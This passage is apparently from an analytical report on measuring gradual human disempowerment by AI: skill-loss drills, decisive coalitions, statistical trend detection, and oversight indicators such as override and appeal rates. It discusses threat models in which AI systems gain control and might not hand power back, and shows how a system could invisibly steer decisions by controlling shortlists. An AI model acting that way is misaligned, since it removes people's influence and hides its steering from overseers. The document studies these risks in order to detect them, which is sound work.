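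The model's main weakness is that capacity can only fall, which better rates wouldn't fix. The equation has no term for training or recruitment, so an institution that keeps delegating will eventually cross any threshold. This is why Sahoo finds a point of no return in all three scenarios, which Sahoo takes as a sign of robustness. If the institution also rebuilt 4 points of its original capacity each year, capacity would level off where the loss and the rebuilding are equal, at 50% with a yearly loss of 8% and at about 27% with a loss of 15%. Whether the decline becomes irreversible depends on the balance between the two rates, and an organisation can measure both.

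### Measuring capacity directly

The simplest measure is a timed drill. Once a year, on a date drawn at random, the payroll firm could switch off its system and ask two people to work out last month's pay for 40 of its 400 employees. If they take a day, the whole payroll would need 20 person-days, or four people for a working week. If the same drill takes two days the following year, the firm would need eight people for that week. The firm should count errors as well as hours. Drills also give practice, which slows the decline they measure. A firm that tests the same two people every year will learn little about the rest of its staff.

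Unaided work samples are better for tracking quality. Each year, staff do a standard piece of work of the same difficulty without AI, and assessors mark it without knowing which year it was done. Newcomers' results need to be reported separately, because experienced staff can keep the average high until they retire.

Competitive programming already has contests that measure what people can do without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, and linked them to the entrants of two supervised contests that ban it. Yao points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI when one has used it to practise and the other to avoid practising. Their results in an unaided contest can show the difference. But such contests admit only people who get through qualifying rounds, so results could hold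 steady while the average programmer got worse. A national measure would have to choose its participants at random.

To have a four-in-five chance of picking up a fall in the polyp detection rate from 30% to 25%, a health service would need about 1,250 unaided examinations in each of the two years it compares. One doctor could not supply that many, so results for individual doctors would mostly reflect chance.

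Two further measures cost very little. The first is the number of qualified people for each critical function, counting only those who have done the work unaided in the past year, whatever certificates they hold. Sahoo's list of warning signs includes a related figure, the typical length of service of experts in preventive roles. The second is the time needed to train a replacement, which is most useful when combined with the first. If training a payroll clerk takes six months and each qualified clerk can teach one person at a time, a firm that needs four clerks and has two left can recover in six months. With one left it needs a year, and with none it has to find a teacher elsewhere, which becomes difficult if every other employer has let its clerks go too.

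### Organising the measures for a whole country

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, offer a way to arrange such measures for a country. Their framework has three headings. *Vulnerability* covers the background conditions that make harm more likely, *coping capacity* the means of responding in the immediate aftermath of a shock, and *adaptive capacity* the policies that reduce risk over the longer term. They worked it out for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, but it suits skill loss quite well:

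| Heading | Example for cyberattacks | Possible measure of lost capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | National reliance on digital services | Critical functions that nobody has carried out by hand in the past year |
| Coping capacity | Availability of security professionals | Qualified people per function; time and errors in drills |
| Adaptive capacity | The pipeline of future security staff | Time to train a replacement; newcomers' unaided work samples |

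Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did nothing in response. That definition would have been close to dependence, but they decided it would be too difficult to put into practice. The data could come from officials' own assessments, outside experts or statistics. Self-assessment is the least reliable of these for measuring lost capacity, because a manager who hasn't run a drill can't know how it would go.

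When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on public data about Australia, they couldn't judge whether the country's performance was good enough, because they had no agreed ideal or scores from other countries to compare it with. Much of the data was also out of date, and many sources were rankings, which show only how a country compares with others. If every country lost its payroll clerks at the same rate, the rankings wouldn't change. Drills don't need an agreed ideal or foreign scores because they have a natural standard, which is whether people could do the work before the harm began. The framework also covers only a single moment, so a government would have to repeat the assessment to see a decline.

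### Which skills are worth keeping?

People have long given up skills that machines made unnecessary, and mostly they've been right to. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which took over raw calculation and left accountants more time for tax and bookkeeping strategy. New tools can also add abilities, and in Choudhuri's survey 36.9% of the developers described doing work they couldn't do before. On this view, a falling score on an unaided test may only mean that people have stopped practising something they no longer need.

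Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, summed up this attitude to the Polish study as "who cares if more cancer is identified". The attitude is fair if patients end up better off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, which found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. But they suspect that the trials overstate this gain, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have become less careful when working without AI. Doctors' results with AI should therefore be compared with how well they worked before AI arrived.

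Even if we accept the reply, some skills are worth paying to keep, most clearly those that people would need in a failure sooner than anyone could relearn them. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist also quoted by the Science Media Centre, wants doctors to keep their diagnostic skills in case a cyberattack takes the systems down. Wages can wait a few days but training a clerk takes months, so somebody should stay in practice at payroll. Not every firm needs its own clerks, since a shared reserve could serve a whole region if they drilled often enough. People can safely let a skill go if they could relearn it in an afternoon or if nobody would suffer from waiting.

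Supervising automated systems takes skill, even if the systems never fail. Shen and Tamkin think that programmers will need to remember less of the exact form of each command, but will still have to read code, find faults in it and understand the ideas behind it. Their quiz tested those three abilities, and the programmers who had used AI did worse on it. The equivalent skill in payroll is knowing roughly what a night-shift worker should earn. A clerk who has never worked out anyone's pay may find that hard to learn, so trainees may need to do some of the calculations by hand for a while, even though their later work won't require it.

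## How can human influence over decisions be measured?

Influence needs to be measured separately from skill, because the payroll firm's clerks could pass every drill and still have no say in what the firm pays its night shift. Influence is also harder to measure, partly because researchers disagree about where it comes from.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues think much of people's influence comes from being needed. A state that needs its citizens' taxes has a reason to look after them, and it also needs people to carry out its decisions. Police and soldiers can refuse an order, and officials use judgement when they apply a law, so a government can't go far beyond what these people will accept. If AI systems did this work, this check would weaken even if the constitution stayed the same. Elections would continue, but politicians might ask AI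 which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

Historical cases provide some support for this. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed educated workers and democracy followed about two generations later. They also cite *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. These states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without asking citizens for much, and citizens who pay little tax participate less in politics.

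*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, extends the comparison to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are well off by world standards. But these citizens have little say in how their rulers govern, so the two countries are better examples of prosperity without influence, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

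Norway is a counterexample. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), taxes on company profits supplied 28.8% of Norwegian tax revenue in 2023, against an OECD average of 11.9%, and much of that money comes from oil and gas. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil money may therefore help existing rulers keep power more than it weakens established democracies. But Norway still raises 45% of its tax revenue from personal income tax and social contributions, close to the OECD average of 49%, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its workers.

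People whose work was needed have also often lacked influence because they were not free to withhold it. Plantation owners in the American South, for example, could not have grown their cotton without enslaved workers, who had no vote.

The analogy with oil also assumes that governments will collect large sums from AI. In the main scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models the EU, automation raises value added by 12% but shifts income from work to capital, which governments tax more lightly. If public services expand with demand, automating more of the public sector adds to the pressure on public finances in all but two member states. If foreign investors own all the new capital, the pressure rises even without that expansion. Unlike an oil state, a government in this position would be short of money and would still depend on its workers' taxes.

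Taxing AI more heavily would help the budget, but it would also make governments more like those of oil states. *Position* recommends that governments introduce such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. By the paper's own reasoning, though, a state that relied on this revenue would need its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because redistribution protects people's incomes but leaves them dependent on the state.

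### Could votes, property and law be enough?

Retired people are good evidence that people can keep their influence after they stop working. Most no longer earn a wage, yet politicians seek their votes, their savings give them a claim on companies' profits, and courts uphold their pension rights. If everyone had the same protections, perhaps a whole population could stop working and still govern itself.

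Pensioners can keep their influence without working, but they live among people who still work and who expect to retire one day. The officials who pay pensions and the judges who protect them are also human. It would be harder for a whole population to keep its influence without work.

Property may also protect people less than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Their land gave them limited help because most of the growth came from industry. Still, the aristocrats lost out to other people, and a public fund with shares in the fastest-growing AI companies would be better placed than they were.

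Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that in gradual scenarios feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means, and organise. Their beliefs can change the outcome. In a bank run, for example, depositors who expect a bank to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. A widespread belief that AI was taking over decisions might likewise lead to strikes, bans or new laws long before people had lost their influence.

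This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition. They argue that a remedy in one area, such as redistribution, tends to weaken people in another, and that countries that hold back will fall behind those that don't. Timing is a more serious problem for Jedlička, because strikes lose force as employers stop needing the strikers, so resistance that would succeed early might fail later. Jedlička offers historical parallels mainly as illustrations, and they come from times when states and employers still needed people.

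Whether a loss of human influence is permanent matters because late resistance could still succeed if people were able to undo the loss. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain how these would stop giving people a realistic chance to regain their influence.

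In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of human control might be permanent. AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it back, and removing the systems from many institutions might be too costly and complex. The first reason assumes that AI systems already have control. The other two are plausible and are matters of degree, which an organisation can check by running drills to test people's skills and by estimating what a return to human decisions would cost.

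The dispute is partly empirical. Suppose that over 20 years some countries came to raise a much smaller share of their revenue from taxes on work, and others did not. If elections, courts and appeals worked equally well in both groups, the claim that people's influence depends on their being needed would look much weaker. Testing that claim requires measuring how much people are needed separately from how much influence they have.

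### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, measure influence by asking which groups can settle a decision. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree. It is *minimal* if removing any one member would end that power.

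A five-seat pay committee that decides by majority has 16 decisive coalitions: ten groups of three, five groups of four, and the whole committee. Only the ten groups of three are minimal.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. If the committee is all human, there are ten minimal coalitions. Each has three members, all of them people, and each seat belongs to six of the ten.

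They also describe three ways people could lose influence. One is *AI enfranchisement*, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. The table shows how the ten minimal coalitions change as AI systems take over seats on the committee.

| AI seats | Human seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
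| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, people still hold a majority, but they can settle a decision without an AI vote only if all three agree. With three AI seats, people always need an AI vote, while the three AI members can settle any decision if they agree. The number of all-human minimal coalitions drops most with the first AI seat, from ten to four, while the human share of seats falls only from 100% to 80%. Counting all-human coalitions therefore gives an earlier warning than counting seats. The size of the minimal coalitions and the number that each seat belongs to stay the same throughout.

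Size does change with *human disenfranchisement*, the pathway in which people lose their decision-making roles. If the firm abolishes two of the five seats, any two of the remaining three members can decide. If it abolishes two more, the one remaining member decides alone. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) uses the same concept and calls the only member of a decisive coalition a dictator.

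Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, and suggest monitoring how far away it is. But a committee of five people who must all agree also meets this formal condition, because only the whole committee can settle anything. Each member still has influence through a veto. Judging whether people have lost influence therefore also requires knowing who belongs to the coalition.

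Counting coalitions also does not account for members who vote alike. Suppose that two AI seats run on the same model and always vote together, while the three people vote yes or no independently and at random. The AI pair is on the winning side whenever at least one person agrees with it, which happens in 7 cases out of 8, or 88%. Each person is on the winning side in only 5 cases out of 8, or 63%. If all five voted independently, each would be on the winning side 69% of the time. The table's row for two AI seats is the same whether they vote together or independently.

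### What a count of seats can't show

An AI system without a seat can still determine the result by choosing which options the members see. Moon and Boudreaux call this third pathway *agenda control*. Suppose that five people have to choose a payroll supplier from X, Y and Z, and that their preferences are as follows:

- Two members prefer X to Y, and Y to Z.
- Two members prefer Y to Z, and Z to X.
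- One member prefers Z to X, and X to Y.

An AI system shortlists two of three suppliers, X, Y and Z, and five people each vote for the one they prefer. If the system leaves out Z, X beats Y by three votes to two. If it leaves out X, Y beats Z by four to one. If it leaves out Y, Z beats X by three to two. The system can therefore make any of the three win, even though all ten minimal coalitions consist only of people. Circular preferences like these may be uncommon, but even when one supplier would beat each of the others, the system can stop it from winning by leaving it off the shortlist.

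Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people don't know about the options they never saw. An organisation could test for it by restoring one rejected option to each shortlist in a random sample, without telling the members which one it was. If the system normally shortlists three options and all four are equally good, members should choose the restored one about a quarter of the time. A rate near a quarter would mean that the system had been rejecting options as good as those it kept, while a rate near zero would mean that it had mostly removed options nobody wanted.

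People can also keep their votes but stop using their own judgement. If all five members approve every AI recommendation, the three metrics still show full human control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that some users asked for complete scripts for personal decisions involving their values, then seemed to follow them word for word. Others treated the AI as an authority. In user feedback data, potentially disempowering interactions became more common over time, though the researchers couldn't establish why. These are private choices, so they are only weak evidence of how officials or managers behave.

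Boudreaux sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Employers could use the same approach to measure human influence, by having officials record their own decisions in a random sample of cases before they see the system's recommendation. If officials disagreed with the recommendation in 12% of cases at first but overruled it in only 2%, then seeing it changed their minds in 10%. Some of those changes may have been for the better, so somebody would have to check whether the first decision or the recommendation was right.

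RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decisions. The same model might advise one committee and replace another, so auditing the organisations that use it would be more informative than auditing the model alone.

### Labour taxes as a share of revenue

The share of tax revenue that comes from work is a rough measure of how much a government needs its workers. In 2023, the latest year for which the OECD has a full breakdown, personal income tax supplied 23.7% of tax revenue in the average member country and social contributions supplied 25.5%, for a total of 49.2%. The total ranged from 14% in Colombia to 65% in Germany.

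Differences between countries mean little. Chile raises 15% of its tax revenue from these two taxes and the United States 64%, but that doesn't mean Chileans have a quarter of Americans' influence over their government. Chile gets 42% of its revenue from value added tax, which people also pay when they shop. Changes within a country over time are more useful. The table shows the OECD average for the same two taxes.

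| Year | Share of GDP | Share of tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 11.3% | 45% |
| 1990 | 16.4% | 53% |
| 2000 | 16.9% | 51% |
| 2010 | 15.8% | 50% |
| 2015 | 16.6% | 50% |
| 2023 | 17.0% | 50% |

The last column is one average divided by another, so its figure for 2023 differs slightly from 49.2%. The group of countries has also grown since 1965. The share has hardly moved since 2000, although labour's share of income has fallen in many of these countries.

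If anything, more recent figures suggest that taxes on labour are rising. In 2024, personal income tax rose as a share of GDP in 28 of the 36 countries with data, and social contributions rose in 26. The OECD (2025) explains that governments had raised effective tax rates on labour to meet spending pressures. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) reports that taxes and contributions, less cash benefits, took 35.1% of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage in 2025, the highest since 2016.

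Higher tax rates can hide a shrinking tax base. Suppose wages make up 55% of GDP and the government takes 31% of them, or about 17% of GDP. If wages fall to 50% of GDP and the government raises its rate to 34%, it still collects 17% of GDP. Wage tax revenue as a share of GDP stays the same, while the government becomes more dependent on a smaller base. Statistical offices should therefore publish this indicator together with the tax rate and labour's share of income.

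Personal income tax also falls on pensions, savings and business profits. The OECD (2025) has split it by source for 29 countries. Denmark raises 57% of its tax revenue from the two taxes combined, but only 39% from income tax on employees' pay (17.1% of GDP, out of total revenue of 44.0% of GDP). A quarter of Danish income tax comes from pensions and social benefits. The state pays many of these itself, so taxing them doesn't show that it needs anyone's work.

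The indicator could also fall for reasons other than AI. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) lists both shrinking working-age populations and labour-replacing technology as pressures on labour tax revenue. Dividing that revenue by the working-age population would help separate the two effects.

### How often officials overrule the system

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people overrule AI recommendations. This rate is easy to collect if the software records both the recommendation and the final decision, but a fall in it can be a good or bad sign.

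Suppose that a benefits office's system gets 10% of cases wrong and officials catch 80% of the errors. They overrule 8% of its recommendations, and 2% of final decisions are wrong. Five years later, they overrule only 1.6%. The system may have improved, so that it gets only 2% of cases wrong and officials still catch 80% of the errors, which leaves 0.4% of decisions wrong. Or the system may still get 10% of cases wrong and officials may now catch only 16% of the errors, which leaves 8.4% of decisions wrong.

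If officials overrule a system less often, the system may have improved or the officials may have become worse at checking it. The office can distinguish the two by planting some recommendations that it knows to be wrong and stopping them before they take effect. If officials caught 80 out of 100 planted errors at the start and catch 16 out of 100 now, they have become worse at checking. The test would still miss cases where officials overrule a correct recommendation, so the office should also check a sample of the recommendations they overrule. Managers can also affect how often staff disagree with the system, for example by making them write a page of reasons each time, which will make them disagree less often.

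### How often appeals succeed

Officials can overrule an automated system's decisions, and the people affected can influence them through appeals. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* argues that AI is democratically legitimate only if identifiable people have authority over its decisions and others can contest them. If appeals never succeed, people have little chance to contest decisions this way.

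The success rate of appeals can mislead, however, because it covers only the people who appeal. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions in a year, and 200 people appeal and 80 win, a success rate of 40%. The next year the office makes its form longer, and only the 50 people with the strongest cases complete it. If 30 of them win, the success rate rises to 60%, but corrected decisions fall from 80 to 30. The office should publish both numbers and have people review a random sample of the cases that were not appealed, deciding each one again. If 5% of those decisions turned out to be wrong, about 500 people a year would have had good grounds to appeal but did not.

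Appeals may also succeed less often if the reviewer consults the same AI system that made the original decision, because the system may repeat that decision. An office could test this by sending some appeals to reviewers who don't use the system and comparing the success rates.

### How many decisions no person reviews

The share of decisions that no person reviews is the most direct of these indicators, but it treats all decisions as equally important. Suppose a welfare office makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 90,000 renew a payment and 10,000 refuse or stop one. If the system handles all the renewals alone, 90% of decisions go unreviewed. If it then takes over half of the decisions to refuse or stop a payment, the figure rises only to 95%, but 5,000 people a year are refused a payment or lose one without anyone looking at their case. Separate figures for each type of decision would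 show the change.

The indicator would also count a case as reviewed if an official only glanced at it. An official who approves 400 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each. Boudreaux proposes tracking how much time people have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions each system handles. A careful review is impossible below some minimum time, though having more time doesn't prove that a review was careful.

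A person can also influence decisions without reviewing any of them. An official who sets the income limit for a benefit affects every case that follows. A public register of automated decisions should therefore record who can change each system's rules and when someone last changed them.

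## Which statistical methods detect slow change without a preset limit?

Suppose that people decide 80% of the pay awards in a country, AI systems decide the rest, and the human share falls by 0.3 percentage points a year. Chance events also move each year's figure up or down, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The change from one year to the next includes the chance variation from both years, which together has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The human share would therefore rise in about four years out of ten, and in those years officials could reasonably say that the decline had stopped.

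Statisticians can detect a slow change in economic dependence on automated systems without first deciding what level would be dangerous. But every method takes time and relies on assumptions that economic data often violate.

### How long does a trend test take?

The simplest method fits a straight line through the yearly readings and asks whether its slope could be chance. The answer depends on the slope's *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimated slope and the true one:

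SE = σ / √(Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²) = σ × √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1)))

Here σ is the yearly noise, *n* is the number of yearly readings, *t* is the year and *t̄* is the middle year. With 11 readings and noise of 1 point, the standard error is √(12/1320), or 0.095 points a year. The drift of 0.3 is about 3.1 times as large, which gives the test roughly an 80% chance (its *power*) of detecting the drift at the usual 5% significance level. After only five years, about the length of a parliament, the power is roughly 10%, so a government that found "no significant trend" in its first five years of data would have very little evidence against a drift of this size.

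The 11-year wait applies when each year's noise is independent of the last. In economic series, a bad year tends to follow a bad year because the effects of recessions and long contracts carry over. This correlation between one year's noise and the next, called *autocorrelation* (φ), multiplies the standard error by about √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)), which is 2.4 when φ is 0.7. The wait then grows from 11 years to roughly 19, by which time the human share has fallen by more than 5 points.

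Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues calculated how long it takes to detect a trend in environmental measurements in *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (1998). In one of their examples, a 90% chance of detecting the trend from monthly data requires 16.3 years without autocorrelation and 23.4 years when the autocorrelation, φ, is 0.5. Estimating φ also takes years. For one ozone record, their formula gave a wait of about 14 years, but if φ had been estimated from only two years of data, the true wait could have been from 9 to 20 years. A statistical office that starts a new series on AI should therefore be wary of promising a date by which it will know whether there is a trend.

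Ignoring autocorrelation makes false alarms common. According to Kirchner (1996), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, a slope test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 30% of the time when the autocorrelation is 0.5, and more than half the time when it is 0.9. Collecting more data the same way doesn't help. Kirchner also warns that testing only the part of a series where someone has already seen a trend makes the problem worse. Some fluctuations may last even longer, and Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Naturally Trendy*, examine what such long-term persistence would mean for trends in climate and river records, where a slow natural swing can look like a lasting change.

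Halving the noise in the pay-award series would cut the time needed to detect a trend from 11 years to about 8. Changing the measurement partway through lengthens the wait, because the analyst has to estimate the size of the break as well as the slope. A break in the middle of the series would raise the wait from 11 years to about 17. This agrees with Weatherhead and colleagues, who found that sudden shifts in level can lengthen the wait by half or more. The US Census Bureau introduced a break of this kind when it reworded its question on AI use.

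### Adding up small shortfalls

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from a baseline until they reach a total that chance would rarely produce. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and factories still use it to detect machines slowly going out of adjustment. *CUSUM Control Charts*, the manual for the statistics program JMP, recommends it for small shifts such as a gradual drift.

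To watch for a fall, the analyst takes each year's shortfall from the baseline, subtracts a small allowance for noise, and adds the result to the running total. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. The table applies this to eight invented readings of the human share of pay awards. The underlying share falls by 0.3 points a year from a baseline of 80%, and the allowance is 0.5 points.

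| Year | Reading | Shortfall from 80, less 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 78.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 80.0 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 77.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 79.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 77.4 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 77.4 | 2.1 | 7.4 |

A common choice is to signal when the total passes four standard deviations, which is 4 points here. The chart signals in year 7. By then, no single reading has fallen to 77, which is three standard deviations below the baseline and the usual limit for one reading. A trend test becomes significant in year 8, sooner than usual because the noise in these readings happens to be small.

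The figure of 4 is a preset limit, but it applies to the accumulated evidence, not to the human share itself. To choose it, officials need to decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, but not whether a share of 75% or 60% would be dangerous. The usual guide is the *average run length*, the average number of readings before a signal. With these settings and no real change, it is about 335 readings, so an office with yearly data would wait about 335 years on average for a false alarm.

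The chart beats the trend test partly because the analyst supplies the baseline and the size of the noise, which the trend test has to estimate. Relying on these supplied values is also the chart's main weakness. If the true share had been steady at 79% and the office had set the baseline at 80% by mistake, the total would rise by about half a point a year, and the chart would give a false alarm after about eight years. Autocorrelation also produces false alarms, because a run of low years adds up just as a real decline does. An office can raise the limit to compensate, but the chart will then take longer to detect a real decline.

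### Dating a change

A cumulative sum can show that a series has changed but is less informative about when. Change-point models estimate when the level, trend or variability of a series shifted. In the Bayesian version, the analyst gives each possible date a starting probability, then updates it according to how well a change on that date fits the readings.

One way to analyse the first seven readings in the table is to assume that the share either stayed at 80% throughout or dropped to 78% at the start of one of the seven years. A reading of 77.4 is about 24 times as likely if the level is 78 as if it is 80. A reading of 80.0 is about seven times as likely if the level is still 80. Multiplying these ratios together from a given year onwards shows how well a drop in that year fits the readings. An analyst who starts with a 50% chance of no change, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the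 seven years, ends up more than 99% sure that the share dropped. A sceptic who starts with only a 1% chance of any drop ends up 64% sure. Their estimates get closer as more readings come in.

The analyst would also be 82% sure that the drop came in year 4 or year 5, but the readings come from a steady decline that started in year 1. A model that allows only a single step will fit a step even to a steady decline, and officials might then look for a law or a product launch in year 5 to explain it. The natural remedy is to compare the step with a steady slope, but that needs more data. Even given the true rate of decline, the seven readings favour the slope by only about four to one.

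Change-point models are better suited to series that change abruptly. The American labour share, which fell sharply after 2000, is a plausible example. But such a model will also detect shifts caused by a reworded survey or a new way of counting the self-employed, so the office needs a dated list of every change in method to compare with the model's estimated change dates.

### Looking again every year

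Monitoring means testing the same series repeatedly, and ordinary tests aren't designed for that. A 5% test used once gives a false alarm one time in 20. If the analyst repeats a simple comparison with the baseline each time a new reading arrives, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 14% after five looks and 19% after ten, and it keeps rising.

*Sequential tests* let the office check for a decline as often as it likes. Abraham Wald developed the first of them in the 1940s for industrial quality control. They can be understood as a bet. Suppose a sceptic claims that the human share is steady at 80%. Someone who suspects a decline starts with £1 and bets against the sceptic every year, at odds that would be fair if the sceptic were right. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20, so the office can reject the sceptic's claim at the 5% level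 if the stake ever reaches £20.

The stake is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better the readings fit a decline than a steady share. If the bet is on a decline of exactly 0.3 points a year, the readings in the table raise the stake to about £22 in year 5, two years before the cumulative sum signals. A bet on a decline of 1 point a year falls to less than a penny by year 3 and never recovers, even though the share is falling. Since nobody would know the right rate in advance, the usual solution is to split the £1 among several rates. Dividing it equally among 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 point a year gives £10 in year 5, £11 in year 6 and £213 in year 7, so the test signals at the same time as the cumulative sum. Its advantage is that the 5% limit on false alarms covers all future years together, whereas a cumulative-sum chart is certain to give a false alarm eventually.

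The guarantee holds only if the sceptic's claim correctly describes a steady series, including its noise and autocorrelation. Revised data, such as those on the American labour share, cause another problem because a revision can change the result of a bet already settled. An office could avoid this by testing only first estimates against a baseline also made from first estimates. Following many indicators also produces more false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 5%, an office with 12 indicators could wait for an indicator's stake to reach £240, instead of £20, before raising an alarm.

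### Comparing exposed with unexposed groups

The surest way to detect a slow change sooner is to remove noise unrelated to AI. A recession, for example, affects employment both in jobs that AI can do and in jobs that it can't, so tracking the difference between the two groups cancels out most of the recession's effect.

Suppose that yearly noise has a standard deviation of 1 point in each group and that the two groups share 90% of its variance. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or 0.45 points. If AI lowers the exposed group's figure by 0.3 points a year and does not affect the other group's, a trend test on the difference needs about seven years, compared with 11 for a test on the exposed group alone. If the groups share only half the variance, the difference is as noisy as the single series, and if they share less, it is noisier.

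This is how researchers found the gap in young people's employment in American payroll records. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, and the arguments about education and remote work concern whether that assumption holds. Analysts should also check the years before the event. A 2026 study by Tucker, summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, found less early-career hiring in exposed industries and states immediately after ChatGPT appeared, but in the adjusted estimates some of the decline may have begun earlier.

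The comparison also assumes that the unexposed group is unaffected. If 1,000 people leave exposed jobs and all find work in unexposed ones, the difference between the groups changes by 2,000 jobs even though total employment stays the same. For dependence, the more worrying error is missing a real change. As AI systems spread to nearly every employer, the unexposed group disappears, and two groups that become dependent at the same rate show no difference. Comparisons are therefore most useful in the early years, and an office would still need to track the level of dependence in each group to notice a change that affects everyone.

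### The tests behind the Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker is the most developed attempt to judge slow economic change against history. It follows 12 American indicators of "transformation", which the lab defines as an economic change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked whether progress in computing could make economic growth accelerate without limit. In his model, the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information capital (computers and software) can replace other inputs. If it is below 1, cheaper computing eventually stops speeding up growth, because labor and materials limit production. If it is above 1, production increasingly shifts to information capital, which helps produce more information capital,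 and growth keeps accelerating.

Nordhaus simulated the second case with an elasticity of 1.25 and a 10% yearly improvement in capital. Growth looked unremarkable for decades, then accelerated sharply after about 70 years. Capital eventually received almost all of the income, yet wages were growing by 200% a year by year 80. He then looked for the same pattern in American data.

| Nordhaus's test | Result in 2015 | In the Stanford tracker? |
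|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards industries with fast productivity growth | Negative | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Yes |
| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | Negative | No |
| Capital rises rapidly relative to output | Negative | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Positive | Yes |
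| Wage growth speeds up | Negative | No |

Even the two positive results implied a distant date. Nordhaus's simulated economy passes 20% growth a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. The American share had risen 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. He was also unsure why the share was rising. His estimates allowed the trend to change in 1990 and 2000, and the change in 2000 looks highly significant, at nearly nine times its standard error. But he mentions no correction for autocorrelation in his table, and without one the result would look more certain than it is.

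Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the six tests in a revised list that Nordhaus published in 2021. The lab drops the elasticity of substitution and the growth that official accounts miss because nobody can measure them regularly enough. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, which could rise if capital accumulates before automation raises output much, then fall as each unit of capital produces far more. The lab adds indicators such as energy use and real interest rates. Interest rates should rise before a boom because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save unless returns are high.

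### How the lab grades an indicator

The lab first defines each indicator so that a rise points towards transformation. It converts shares to *logits*, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), so that simulated shares stay between 0% and 100%. It then fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for autocorrelation in the noise.

The lab then runs a *bootstrap*, using the fitted trend and noise to generate many artificial histories. It refits the model to each history and simulates what could have followed after 2019. Refitting lets the range of simulated values reflect the uncertainty in a trend estimated from about 23 years of data. The lab then compares the real data, averaged over a year, with the simulated values. An indicator counts as contradictory evidence at or below their 20th percentile, neutral between the 20th and 80th, mild evidence from the 80th, and strong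 evidence from the 95th.

The least obvious step is where the simulated values are centred. The lab doesn't extend the old trend beyond 2019. It holds the trend flat from 2010, so the range of "normal" values lies around each indicator's fitted level in that year. The July 2026 update gave these results:

| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of business assets |
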